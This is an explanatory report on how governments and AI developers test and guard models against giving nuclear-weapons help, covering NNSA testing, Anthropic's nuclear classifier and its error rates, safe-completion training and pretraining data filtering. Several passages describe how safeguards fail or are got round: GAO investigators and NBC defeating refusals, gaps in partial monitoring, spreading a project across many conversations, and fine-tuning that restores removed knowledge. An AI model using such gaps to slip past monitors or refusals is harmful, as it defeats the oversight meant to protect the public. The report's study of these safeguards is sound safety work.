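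Anthropic has said that any developer could build safeguards like its own in partnership with the NNSA. The Frontier Model Forum is trying to help its members develop a shared understanding of nuclear threats and evaluations, but it can't give them the secret information that the NNSA has.

In July 2026 Representatives Celeste Maloy of Utah and Sara Jacobs of California introduced the AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act, or ATOMIC Act, which would require the largest AI companies to cooperate with government testing. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the DOE would have to set up a nuclear evaluation programme that draws on the national laboratories. The programme would test whether a model can generate sensitive nuclear information or get around its own safeguards, and whether it behaves deceptively or unpredictably in high-stakes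 situations. Companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to provide secure access and technical information, with protection for their trade secrets. The programme would last seven years, and the DOE would report to Congress within the first year and annually after that.

The bill would put much of Biden's instruction into law, where a new president could not simply rescind it. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that it was before the House science committee at the end of July. This is an early stage, and most bills get no further. The spending limit is an imperfect guide to danger, because a developer can train a capable model for far less than $2 billion and publish its weights, though the NNSA can test such a model without anyone's cooperation.

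### Testing outside the United States

Britain is probably best placed to do similar work. It has its own nuclear weapons scientists, it has exchanged weapons information with the United States under a treaty since 1958, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests American models before release. But AISI does not appear to have published any nuclear results, and in September 2026 its access to new models became less certain.

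Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting AISI test it first. This had not happened with an Anthropic model before, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". Neither company had confirmed the report when ITPro published.

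As Politico described it, this restricts who tests a model first but doesn't ban later testing. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month. But when a company is about to launch a model, a second tester can easily run out of time to test it at all. The NNSA's pilot spent about ten months on two models, while Anthropic's two September launches were three weeks apart. In response, AISI said that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it still works closely with the US government and both companies.

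A British test of a model's nuclear knowledge would need the same access, although the dispute was not about nuclear testing. If American agencies test in secret and no other government gets the model before release, nobody independent can find out before then that the Americans missed something. Foreign testers could still examine the public version, but it would refuse many of their questions.

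The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not appear to test models for weapons knowledge. It would be poorly suited to doing so, because most of its member states have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the governments that have them would be very unlikely to give its staff the secrets needed to grade the models' answers. The IAEA would be better suited to testing whether a model could help someone hide nuclear material from inspectors, since it has its own expertise in that subject.

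France, Russia and China all have people who could judge a model's answers about weapons, but none of them is known to have announced such tests. They could run them without seeing any American secrets if they knew how to design a good test. The NNSA's Office of International Nuclear Security, which helps other countries protect nuclear material, is already thinking about sharing methods in this way. It asked 15 experts from the national laboratories what it should do about AI. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) reports that the experts wanted the office to give partners guidance on how to evaluate AI systems, but not to certify products or set performance benchmarks. One of them thought the office would have to do some testing itself to teach it, though without producing "a matrix of acceptable or unacceptable things". The experts were discussing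 AI for guarding nuclear sites, such as software that scans camera footage for intruders. Offering guidance without certification or benchmarks would also suit tests of weapons knowledge, because a government can explain how it runs a test without revealing the answers.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The case for keeping results secret is unusually good for tests of nuclear weapons knowledge. If the NNSA announced that a model had answered a particular question correctly, it would be confirming the answer, which its staff are not allowed to do even for claims already in print. A weapons programme could use a list of the subjects on which a model did well to decide which model to use and what to ask it. Even announcing only that one company's model had failed would attract people seeking weapons information to it before the company could fix the problem.

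Testing in secret also lets the NNSA cover steps that unclassified tests have to leave out, and check the answers against what its scientists know.

But secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging how good the test was. Suppose the NNSA told Anthropic that Claude had revealed nothing dangerous. That could mean the model was safe, the testers did not try hard, or they used a version that refused to answer. If Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute is right that Claude never had any nuclear secrets to reveal, even a careless test would have found nothing, so a clean result would be little evidence that the same testers would catch a more capable model.

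The number of attempts matters too. If testers make n independent attempts to get a dangerous answer and all of them fail, the true success rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 / n

After 300 failed attempts the rate could be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. Red-teamers learn from earlier attempts, so the attempts are not really independent and the formula is only a rough guide. Still, a result based on 3,000 attempts deserves much more trust than one based on 300, and the NNSA has not said which figure is closer to the number of attempts it made.

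It could publish that number without helping anyone build a weapon. It could also, without disclosing any physics, name the models it tested, give the dates and the hours of expert time, and say whether it had versions that don't refuse and whether any finding had led a company to delay or change a model. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has similarly demanded that the government release the White House's voluntary framework. Tim Harper, who works at the group, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

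Outsiders with security clearances could check the parts that have to stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes this for the cyber benchmarks because it thinks an agency that both sets a standard and decides who meets it has nobody to catch its errors. Under its plan, government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would assess the evaluation standards, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The extra step would take time, which is scarce when the government has a model for only 30 days.

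The idea would be harder to apply to nuclear weapons because most experts on them work for the NNSA's own laboratories. One laboratory could check another's tests, just as Livermore and Los Alamos have long reviewed each other's weapons work. The reports to Congress in the ATOMIC Act would be a weaker check, but at least someone outside the executive branch would learn what the tests had found.

### Access to government data

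Khlaaf also objects to the partnerships themselves, questioning whether largely unregulated private AI companies should gain access to highly sensitive national security data.

Anthropic's account of its work with the NNSA partly answers this objection. According to the account, the agency kept certain information classified and cleared a list of indicators for Anthropic to see. In the tests of Claude, the main thing shared was the model, which the company gave to the government. Private contractors have also had access to nuclear secrets for decades, under security clearances and the threat of prison, because they run the weapons laboratories. But those contractors don't sell a chatbot to the public, so they have less use for the data outside the job.

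Her objection applies more strongly to the government's wider plans for AI. Around the end of 2025 the NNSA, seeking long-term collaborations, asked AI developers and others for ideas about developing AI in classified settings, preparing data to train it, and building "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* announced that the weapons laboratory had widened its staff's use of Claude. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises a related plan to use generative AI to speed up the licensing of civil and military nuclear facilities. Licensing papers can contain details of a plant's design and security that would help a saboteur.

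A model trained on weapons data would contain the secrets that Khlaaf says Claude lacks, so its safeguards could not be dismissed as theatre. The government would have to keep the weights as secure as the documents used to train the model, and decide which of the developer's employees could work on the model. The government has not published rules for either.

These plans also make the NNSA a likely customer of the companies whose models it tests, so it may be slow to declare those models dangerous. But the NNSA also has more to lose than anyone if a model gives away weapons secrets, and it has reason to test closely any product it plans to rely on. Because the results are secret, outsiders can't tell which motive is stronger.

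## The classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA built for nuclear conversations

In August 2025, after NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude, Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the agency and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The classifier labels conversations that seem to be about developing a nuclear weapon. It appears to be the only safeguard specific to nuclear weapons that an AI developer has described in any detail.

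### From a list of indicators to a classifier

The NNSA first gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are topics and technical details that suggest a conversation concerns weapons development. Agency staff based the list on what they had learned from questioning Claude. According to Anthropic, it is meant to separate such conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The public can't see the list because it is controlled, but it isn't classified, so Anthropic's staff could read it and build software from it.

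Someone who read the list of indicators would learn which subjects worry the NNSA, but not what its scientists know about them. Knowing the subjects could still help a person who didn't know where to start, which is probably why the government withheld the Nth Country physicists' reading list.

Anthropic and the NNSA could in theory have trained a classifier on secret documents instead. It might have been more accurate, but people can sometimes extract training data from a model, so the classifier would probably have been secret too. Anthropic could then have run it only on government-approved machines, and not to check the public's conversations.

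Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams built a classifier from the list. The company hasn't said whether the teams trained a new model on examples or gave an existing model the list as instructions. Either kind of classifier can consider the meaning of the whole text, whereas a simple keyword filter would flag every mention of plutonium, including one in a school essay on Nagasaki, and miss a worrying question that avoided the obvious words.

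Classifiers like this usually give each text a score, and the developer chooses a cut-off above which the text counts as concerning. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more harmless ones. Anthropic mentions scores but hasn't published its cut-off or explained how it chose it. The choice is partly a policy decision, because it depends on how many innocent users the company is willing to flag to catch one dangerous one.

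### Testing with synthetic prompts

To test a classifier, a developer needs examples that experts have already labelled. The NNSA had real conversations from a year of red-teaming, and Anthropic had those of its users. But the agency had to keep some of its information classified, and the company had to protect its users' data. Anthropic says these differing obligations were harder to deal with than any technical problem.

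Anthropic and the NNSA solved this problem by using made-up examples, known as synthetic data. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

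None of the prompts came from a user's conversation, so Anthropic could show them to the government without exposing anyone. The NNSA was free to share its examples, so prompts generated from them were unlikely to contain secrets. The agency could also say whether a label was right without explaining why. Anthropic still learned a little from each correction about what the NNSA considers dangerous, but far less than it would have from the red-teaming transcripts.

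People with access to weapons secrets are not allowed to correct the answers to unclassified quizzes like the one Jake Hecla wrote for OpenAI. This arrangement partly solves that problem, because such people could check the labels. However, they were judging whether a prompt was worrying, which is easier to discuss openly than whether a technical answer is true.

Synthetic prompts are limited to what their makers thought of. Writing ten variations on each of 30 examples, for instance, would give 300 prompts but only about 30 different ideas. A classifier could do very well on them and still fail on a real conversation unlike any of the examples. Real users also ramble, make mistakes, change the subject and ask about things they have just seen on television. Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and that real traffic was "more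 complex and surprising".

### The August 2025 results

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and labelled no benign prompts as concerning. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) originally described the remaining 5.2% as harmless conversations that the tool had labelled harmful. Axios later corrected the article to say that they were harmful conversations labelled benign.

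Anthropic didn't say how many prompts of each kind it used, but its percentages imply the proportions. If c is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

overall accuracy = 0.948c + 1 × (1 − c)

because the classifier was right about 94.8% of the concerning prompts and all of the benign ones. Setting this equal to 0.962 gives c = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. A test with 300 prompts would therefore have had about 219 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 81 benign ones. FedScoop's "more than 300" fits well. For example, a test with 231 concerning prompts, 12 of them missed, and 85 benign ones would produce exactly the percentages that Anthropic published.

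The classifier made no errors on 81 benign prompts, a good result from a small sample. The 3/n rule for a run of failed attacks applies here too, so with 95% confidence the true error rate could be as high as about 3.7%, or one harmless conversation in 27. Anthropic wrote that the result suggests the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the test supports only the much weaker claim that it would not flag most of them.

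The detection rate also has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for 219 prompts. Both calculations treat the prompts as a random sample of the conversations that matter, but they were not one.

Anthropic may also have tested the classifier on prompts it had already used to improve it. Axios reported that the company used the synthetic prompts for both training and testing, whereas Anthropic mentions only testing. But Anthropic also says it refined its approach after each round of the NNSA's comments. If the final test included prompts from earlier rounds, the score would be too high, because the classifier had already been adjusted to handle them. Researchers normally avoid this by setting aside some examples for the final test. Anthropic hasn't said whether it did so, although it calls the testing preliminary.

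Most headlines reported the 96.2% figure, rounded to 96%, but it is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning, so a program that labelled everything concerning would have scored 73%. In real traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless, a program that labelled everything benign would score close to 100% without detecting any concerning conversations.

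### Why rare misuse leads to many false alarms

Anthropic compares its classifier to a spam filter, but spam is common, while nuclear conversations are rare and concerning ones must be much rarer. A larger share of the classifier's flags would therefore be false alarms, even if it were as accurate as a spam filter.

Nobody has published how many people ask Claude about nuclear weapons with bad intentions, so the following figures are invented. Suppose Claude has 1,000,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, of which 100 are concerning. A classifier that detects 94.8% of those 100 will flag about 95. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations will be concerning.

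The general formula for the share of flags that are genuine is

share = (d × r) / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and r is the share of conversations that are concerning. When r is tiny, f matters far more than d. The table keeps the invented traffic the same and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Genuine detections | Share of flags that are genuine |
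|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | About 95 | 0.3% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | About 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | About 95 | 49% |

A classifier with a 3.7% false-positive rate would have only about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 81 benign prompts, so the first row is close to the worst case that is still plausible after Anthropic's test. The chance is about 44% with a 1% rate and above 90% with the two lower rates, so the test provides little evidence about which of the other rows is right. Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 benign prompts without an error to show that the rate is no higher than 0.01%. A perfect detection rate, by comparison, would add only five genuine detections to each row, though those five might be the most important if careful people are the ones who escape detection.

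The consequences depend on what happens after the classifier flags a conversation. If staff spent five minutes on each of the 10,000 false alarms, the work would take more than 800 hours. They would also read the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong, many of them probably students or engineers.

Anthropic could measure false positives much better than the synthetic test did, without help from the NNSA. It could run the classifier on a large sample of ordinary nuclear conversations, nearly all of which would be harmless, and count how many it flags. Anthropic has already used the classifier on real traffic, so it probably has a rough figure. Publishing that figure would not help anyone build a weapon.

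### What happened on real traffic

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic, alongside its other safeguards. The company has not said what percentage, but Axios described the amount as limited.

The percentage matters because the classifier can't detect anything in conversations it never checks. Suppose, for illustration, that it checked a random 10%. Even if it worked as well as it did in testing, it would have only about a 9.5% chance of flagging any single concerning conversation. If one person held 20 such conversations, the chance of it flagging at least one would be about 86%. Partial monitoring could therefore catch a persistent user fairly reliably, but perhaps only after that person had most of the answers.

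The classifier had no false positives in the test, but it soon produced some with real users. During what Anthropic calls "recent events in the Middle East", presumably the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, it flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons in which users were asking about the news. A question about how close a country is to a bomb can look much the same from a worried newspaper reader as from someone with worse motives, so the classifier's trouble is not surprising.

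Anthropic corrected these mistakes with hierarchical summarization, a process that reviews many flagged conversations together. The name suggests that a model first summarises individual conversations and then the summaries. For example, a hundred questions about the same air strike in the same week would look like public interest in a news story. With that context, the review correctly identified the conversations as harmless.

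A second stage of this kind can greatly reduce the problem of rarity. In the invented example, suppose the review clears 99% of the 10,000 false alarms but also wrongly clears 5% of the 95 genuine detections. About 100 false alarms and 90 genuine cases would remain, so nearly half of the conversations that reached a human would deserve attention. Anthropic hasn't published real figures for either rate. During a crisis, the review might also wrongly clear a dangerous conversation because it resembles the many harmless ones around it.

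Anthropic says that combining the tools makes the system more precise. The combination reduces false alarms but not missed conversations, because the summarization, as Anthropic describes it, reviews only conversations that the classifier has flagged. The two stages are therefore not independent in the way that defence in depth requires. Civilian nuclear plants rely on this principle, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) describes as several independent layers of security, each of which an attacker has to overcome.

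This also limits what the process can do about compilation, where harmless facts add up to something sensitive. A user could spread a project over many unremarkable conversations. Reviewing them together might reveal the pattern, but only if the classifier had flagged enough of them.

Anthropic's main evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is that it flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of the company's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. This was better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, since nobody had written these prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the red-teamers tried or how many the classifier missed. The red-teamers also weren't trying to get past the classifier, as a well-informed attacker would.

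Anthropic gives no example of the classifier catching an outside user planning a weapon. There may have been no such cases, since few people both want a nuclear weapon and have any prospect of building one, or Anthropic may have kept them private.

Nobody can easily measure how many concerning conversations the classifier misses in real use. In the invented example, about five would be among the roughly 990,000 conversations it labelled benign, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 of those to find one. A more practical method would be for testers to do deliberately what the red-teamers did by accident, regularly inserting new concerning prompts into the traffic without telling the safeguards team. Anthropic could then report the share that the classifier caught.

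### Monitoring is not blocking

Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* reported that the classifier can "block" conversations about concerning subjects, such as building nuclear reactors. But Anthropic lists nuclear energy among the benign subjects that the classifier should not flag. The word "block" may also be wrong, because Anthropic says the classifier identifies concerning queries in real time and monitors traffic, but doesn't say that a flag stops Claude from answering.

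A blocking classifier stops an answer before it reaches the user or partway through. A monitoring classifier lets the conversation continue and flags it for review, and the company might then close the account or contact the authorities. Anthropic uses both in its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Real-time classifiers block harmful uses, and more powerful classifiers look offline for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Some users have access to models without these blocks.

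A false positive takes some of the user's privacy and the company's time when a classifier only monitors conversations, but it deprives the user of an answer when the classifier blocks them. In the invented example, a blocking classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate conversations to stop 95 concerning ones. Anthropic would have had a good reason to begin with monitoring, because testing on 81 benign prompts could not show whether the rate was below 1%.

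A failure to block is harder to undo, since nobody can take back an answer the user has read. This is less serious for nuclear weapons than for some other threats, because the user would still have to obtain the nuclear material, which usually takes a long time and gives the authorities other chances to notice. That delay provides little protection against a state that already has the material. Closing the state's account would also achieve little, since a government can open another or use a different model.

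A monitoring classifier could be useful even if Claude knows no nuclear secrets, because users' questions can show what they are trying to do even if Claude answers them badly. Heidy Khlaaf's point that Claude may have no such secrets to reveal is a strong objection to blocking, but it tends to obscure this advantage of monitoring. The advantage depends on someone following up the flags, and Anthropic has not explained what it does with a confirmed case or whether it would tell the NNSA.

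Anthropic's treatment of chemical weapons shows how a company might combine the two methods. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it monitors for chemical risks generally but blocks only high-priority content that has no legitimate use. The same division would suit nuclear subjects. Questions about enrichment or reactor physics have many innocent explanations, whereas a request for a detailed weapon design has almost none outside the weapons laboratories, whose staff shouldn't use a public chatbot for that work.

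Another option is to answer with a less capable model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with new classifiers for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and some other subjects. If one of these is triggered in the Claude app, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release, answers instead, and the app tells the user. A false positive then gives the user a weaker answer instead of no answer. According to *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic prioritised robustness and coverage in these classifiers so that it could release the model sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. It was evidently willing to accept more false positives for biology and cybersecurity than the published results suggest it wanted for nuclear subjects.

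### What has changed since 2025

The 94.8% detection rate is from a preliminary test in 2025, and Anthropic does not appear to have published newer results. The company's account of the classifier still describes it as experimental.

It is also unclear whether the classifier checks users' conversations with the models of 2026. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic describes its standard blocking classifiers for chemical and biological weapons and its new ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation and the development of advanced AI, but doesn't mention the nuclear classifier. The Sonnet 5 card, published on June 30, has no section on nuclear risk. Anthropic may still run the classifier as part of its general monitoring, which applies to many models and might not appear in each model's card.

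Anthropic's later announcement of a wider partnership with the DOE on AI for science also leaves it unclear whether the classifier is still in use. The announcement lists the "co-development" of the classifier among Anthropic's past projects with the department, but that joint work may have ended while the classifier remained in use.

A classifier like this needs maintenance because people may have new kinds of technical conversations with new models, and newly published research may make an old indicator useless or a new one necessary. Anthropic can adjust the software on its own, but it needs the NNSA to judge whether the list of indicators is still right.

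President Trump's 2026 order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology may have made this harder. Agencies had six months to phase the technology out, and an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the DOE was reviewing all its existing contracts with the company and uses of its technology. The order applied to the government's use of the technology, so it did not require Anthropic to switch off a classifier on its own systems. It could still have interrupted the NNSA's advice, and neither side has announced whether the agency has updated the indicators since the order. Relations between Anthropic and the government have since improved, so any interruption may have been short.

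Anthropic had hoped that other companies would copy the method. It promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and called the partnership a possible "blueprint" for any developer. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

No other developer appears to have announced that it has adopted this approach. The Frontier Model Forum mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard in its January 2026 update and links to Anthropic's account, but does not report that any member uses one for this purpose. The Forum's AI-Nuclear workstream aims to develop a shared understanding of such safeguards, so members may be discussing the classifier privately. A company could also have built its own without announcing it.

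Adopting the classifier would probably be harder than "easily" implies. Another company could copy the general procedure from Anthropic's published account, but it would need the NNSA's indicators, or permission to receive Anthropic's version of them, and NNSA staff to check its labels. It would also have to test the classifier on its own traffic, since its users may ask different questions from Claude's. The NNSA would have to do the expert part of this work for every company that joined.

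The other members may also disagree about what a nuclear classifier should look for. Anthropic and the NNSA built theirs to detect conversations about developing weapons, while the experts at the Forum's workshops worried most about theft and sabotage. The Forum worries that a model might help an attacker combine public information about a plant to find its weaknesses, plan a way through its security, or write convincing messages to deceive its staff. It notes that these abilities are not specific to nuclear risks. A conversation about shift patterns, delivery routes or an email to a plant's employees might contain no weapons science, so a classifier built to detect weapons development could label it benign even when it works as intended.

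## Refusal training, filtered training data and models that anyone can modify

Anthropic's nuclear classifier checks conversations from outside the model. Developers also restrict the model itself by training it to decline dangerous requests and sometimes by removing dangerous text from its training data. These restrictions matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and run it without a classifier.

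### Teaching a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. It picks up whatever the documents contain, including a good deal of nuclear physics. Later, in refusal training, the developer shows the model requests paired with suitable answers, then rewards it for responding well to new requests. The model still has the knowledge afterward but has learned not to share it.

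Developers commonly include nuclear weapons among the subjects their models should refuse. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists twelve kinds of serious crime that the company uses to test refusals, one of which is creating or planning CBRN weapons. Another is damaging critical infrastructure, which would presumably include sabotaging a nuclear plant.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training teaches a model when to refuse but not what makes an answer dangerous. They gave the o3 model two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material, one worded slightly more suspiciously than the other. o3 answered one in full and refused the other, although either answer would have been equally useful to someone who meant harm.

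### Safe completions

OpenAI's replacement, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, trains the model to judge its own answer instead of the user's apparent intentions. The model chooses between a full answer, a "safe completion" that stays general, and a refusal that briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

Suppose a student asks how a power reactor keeps its chain reaction steady. Textbooks explain this, so the model should answer fully. The student then asks how reprocessing plants recover plutonium from used reactor fuel. The general idea is public and matters to energy policy, but working details could help someone who wanted the plutonium for a weapon. A safe completion would explain why some countries reprocess fuel and why international inspectors watch it closely, without giving a procedure. If the student next asked how to do it without the inspectors noticing, the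 model should refuse, and might offer to explain how inspections work. A model trained only to comply or refuse would have to either answer the second question in full or refuse it entirely.

This approach suits nuclear subjects because the Department of Energy also separates open from secret information largely by level of detail. But OpenAI can't see exactly how much detail the department allows.

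The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request together with the written safety policy on its subject, and reasons about the policy before it answers. A second model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. In the second stage, the model writes answers to many requests and other models grade them. The reward for each answer is

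r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h either by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The table applies the formula to the question about reprocessing, with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
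| General explanation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Detailed procedure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The first three rows show why the model learns to explain in general terms. The last row shows that a slightly unsafe answer can score higher than a completely safe one if it is helpful enough. This weakness might be acceptable for most subjects, but here a single detail could be what a competent weapons team lacks. The grader also has to recognise the detail as sensitive, which is hard without access to weapons secrets. And because each grade covers one response, the method does little about answers that are harmless individually but sensitive together.

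Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's reasoning model was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones. These two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in the method. Here, safe completions improved safety on ambiguous requests and made little difference on the others. The model trained with safe completions did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with crime, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably less serious.

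The failures also tended to be milder. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared answers to 2,000 requests. For the matched pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

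OpenAI reported no separate results for nuclear requests. The biology results are encouraging because biology poses the same dual-use problem, but a company can more easily write a policy that says which details are dangerous for biology than for nuclear topics. The human reviewers were good at general office work, and most would probably not have noticed a sensitive detail about nuclear material.

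*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe but informative answers, and proposes making refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model refuses. OpenAI has since trained Astra to be more conservative, over a broader range of dual-use subjects, with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. This makes intent a factor again, but judged on more than the wording of one request. A nuclear engineer whom OpenAI flagged by mistake could find the model much less useful.

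### Users who get past the refusals

None of this training reliably stops someone determined to defeat it. An October 2025 NBC News investigation, recorded on the AI Incident Database's *oss-20b* page, found that users could get instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from four OpenAI models, including a small version of GPT-5.

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators used two platforms for a scenario involving explosives and two for an attack on the power grid. They did not test a nuclear scenario. All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators overcame the safeguards and got usable information from each platform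 in less than 12 hours. MeriTalk (2026) notes that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans.

All four companies replied that their products had improved since the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Anthropic objected that the GAO hadn't compared the results with what people could do without a model, and so hadn't measured uplift (how much the answers helped). It also said that the tests couldn't be used to compare platforms, and the GAO agreed. OpenAI found that three of ChatGPT's responses had fallen short of its policies, and said that its newer model, Astra, refused the requests behind them. Google pointed to its usage policy and its checks before launch. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it moderates paid American accounts like the GAO's differently because they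 carry less risk. Anthropic's objection about uplift is a good one, but it doesn't change the finding that the safeguards failed on all four platforms.

### Removing text before training

Some researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's training data so that the model never learns it and can't reveal it. The most detailed public account is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It describes an attempt to keep a model from learning facts about biology that are harmless in themselves but close to what a maker of biological weapons would need.

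They selected documents for removal in two steps:

1. An AI model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 biology documents. A simple program then searched all the training text for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to need any further check.
2. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then read the documents that the search had flagged and remove those that scored above a cut-off.

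The second step uses a classifier to keep harmless documents that happen to contain the listed words. The researchers skipped this step for most of the training text and removed every document the word search had flagged, or 8.4% of documents. They used the classifier only in one version of the final phase of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%. The whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

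The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtered models did little better than chance on the harder of two tests of the unwanted knowledge, and their other abilities did not noticeably decline.

The more important test was whether someone could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new text. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology. The best safeguards added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid those safeguards, so a company adapting a model for innocent reasons could remove them by accident. Fine-tuning on the same articles had no such effect on the filtered models.

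O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, and that someone able to run a hundred could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think the scarcity of good training text might be a bigger obstacle, because the collection they used for fine-tuning was part of a project that cost over $200,000. That scarcity would not stop a government that wanted to restore nuclear knowledge to a model and had its own weapons documents.

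The filtered models also answered questions about dangerous subjects correctly when given a passage containing the answer. A different safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore recover much of what its developer removed. The researchers point out that a user with the same search tool could find the material without the model, but this is less true of a large literature that someone has to search and organise than of a single fact.

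### Developers' own filters

Anthropic has tested a filter meant to cover nuclear material. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a classifier that scored every document for harmful CBRN content and removed those above a threshold. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and gave both multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Filtering reduced the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing would earn 25%, the researchers count this as a 33% reduction:

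(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, and kept about two-thirds of it.

The study doesn't show whether the filter worked on nuclear knowledge. Its questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has none on nuclear weapons. The researchers compared classifiers on harmful documents generated from that same set and harmless documents generated from chemistry and biology questions. When they looked for damage to useful knowledge, they reported separate results for chemistry and biology but not for physics. The published scores could have been the same whether the filter removed every dangerous nuclear document or none of them, and even if it removed half of the material on nuclear engineering.

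Chen and colleagues found that the classifier that did best on synthetic documents needed too much compute to run on all the training text, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than a model trained without filtering. They suggest the filter failed because real documents differed from the synthetic ones. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had a similar problem with synthetic prompts.

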